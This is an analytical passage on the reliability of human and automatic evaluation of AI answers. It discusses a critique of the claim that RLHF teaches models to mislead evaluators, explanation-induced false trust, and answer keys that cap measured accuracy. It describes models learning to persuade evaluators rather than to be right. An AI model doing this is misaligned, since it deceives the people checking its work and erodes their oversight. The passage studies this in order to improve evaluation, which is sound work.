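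It is much less certain how often ordinary training teaches models to mislead human evaluators. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined that study's code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the training examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage. The language model usually couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward hardly depended on whether it did, so it could mainly learn to be persuasive. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

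Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They reran only this setting and didn't repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues replied that they had intentionally limited the reward models' information.

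The human results are still evidence that people can become worse at judging a model after it has been trained, but the critique weakens the claim that this happens under standard conditions. The danger is greatest when a merely persuasive answer can earn the same reward as a right one. A developer can reduce it by giving both the judge and the people checking the judge the source material and enough time to read it.

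Explanations alone have a smaller and less clear effect. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers. The acceptance rates below, for wrong answers, are inferred from the overall accuracy figures.

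| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | about 53% | 53.8% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | about 58% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | about 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade without informing. Their data support a less harsh conclusion, since acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. With only about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, differences of five or six points could be chance. Showing annotators both sides looks promising, but it needs a larger test.

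### Systems better than their assessors

In all these errors, people are too generous or too inconsistent. They can also mark down a correct answer because their own label is wrong. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that an answer key is a ceiling on measurable performance. The key gets a perfect score against itself, so a system loses points when it corrects one of the key's mistakes. Soboroff was objecting to model-written labels in search evaluation, but the argument applies equally to labels written by people.

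In an extreme case published in 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues replaced the human labels in a search evaluation with documents picked at random from the pool, and the best systems appeared to be the worst. Later analysis found that random picks tended to favour documents that many systems had found, so systems scored higher when their results resembled the others'. This hurt the best systems because they had found relevant documents that the others missed.

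The ceiling doesn't always prevent a fair comparison, however. Suppose each item has two possible answers, the key is wrong on a share *e* of them, and a system with accuracy *a* makes its mistakes independently of the key's. Its expected score is

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*.

With a key that is 90% right, a system that is 95% right scores 86% and one that is 99% right scores 89%. Both scores are too low, but the better system still scores higher, even though both systems are more accurate than the key. Soboroff cites a 1998 study by Ellen Voorhees that found a similar result with real assessors. They often disagreed about which documents were relevant, but their disagreements didn't change the relative order of the systems.

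The ranking of systems becomes unreliable when one of them shares the key's mistakes. If the key is wrong on 10% of items, a system that copies all of those mistakes and makes its own on another 1% is right on 89% of items but scores 99%. Soboroff's prediction that a new model will score below an older one is therefore most plausible when the older model wrote the key. A human key carries the same risk if one of the systems was trained on labels from the same people.

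Soboroff also describes how some benchmarks can detect above-human performance by having different people write the key and take the test. In the example, a second person who is right 90% of the time would score 82% against the key, so a system scoring 86% would be ahead of that person. This comparison assumes the system hasn't learned the key-writer's particular habits.

A student that becomes more accurate than its annotators can widen the gap just as one learning the key's errors does, because in both cases people reject more answers that the metric accepts. Expert review can distinguish the two. After training in the 1,000-item example, people mark 42 of the 200 sampled answers wrong. Since there are only two possible answers, either the student or the person is right on each. If experts side with the student on more than half of the 42, the student was more accurate than the annotators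 on this sample. For the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, they would have to side with the student on at least 28.

The experts need some advantage over the original annotators, such as more knowledge, more time or better sources. Wen and colleagues could measure their evaluators' mistakes on the reading questions because three to five people had established the answers without a time limit. The experts also shouldn't know which answer came from the model.

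*Wrong but Useful* (2026) describes a careful version of such a review. Readers checked answers and reference answers without seeing the automatic verdicts, and a label changed only if both readers supported the change. This rule stops one mistaken objection from altering the results, but it leaves split decisions unresolved, so the paper also reports what the results would be if one reader's objection were enough to change a label. A program independently checked answers that were option letters or whole numbers, and it agreed with the model evaluator on at least 99.96% of labels. This agreement is little evidence of how well the evaluator marks symbolic or ambiguous answers, which a simple program can't mark.

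Reviewing only the rejected answers would favour the student, because experts could only raise its score. They should also check a random sample of the 158 answers that people accepted. If they reviewed 40 of those and found four wrong, about 16 of the 158 would be wrong, enough to cancel 16 reversals among the 42 rejected answers.
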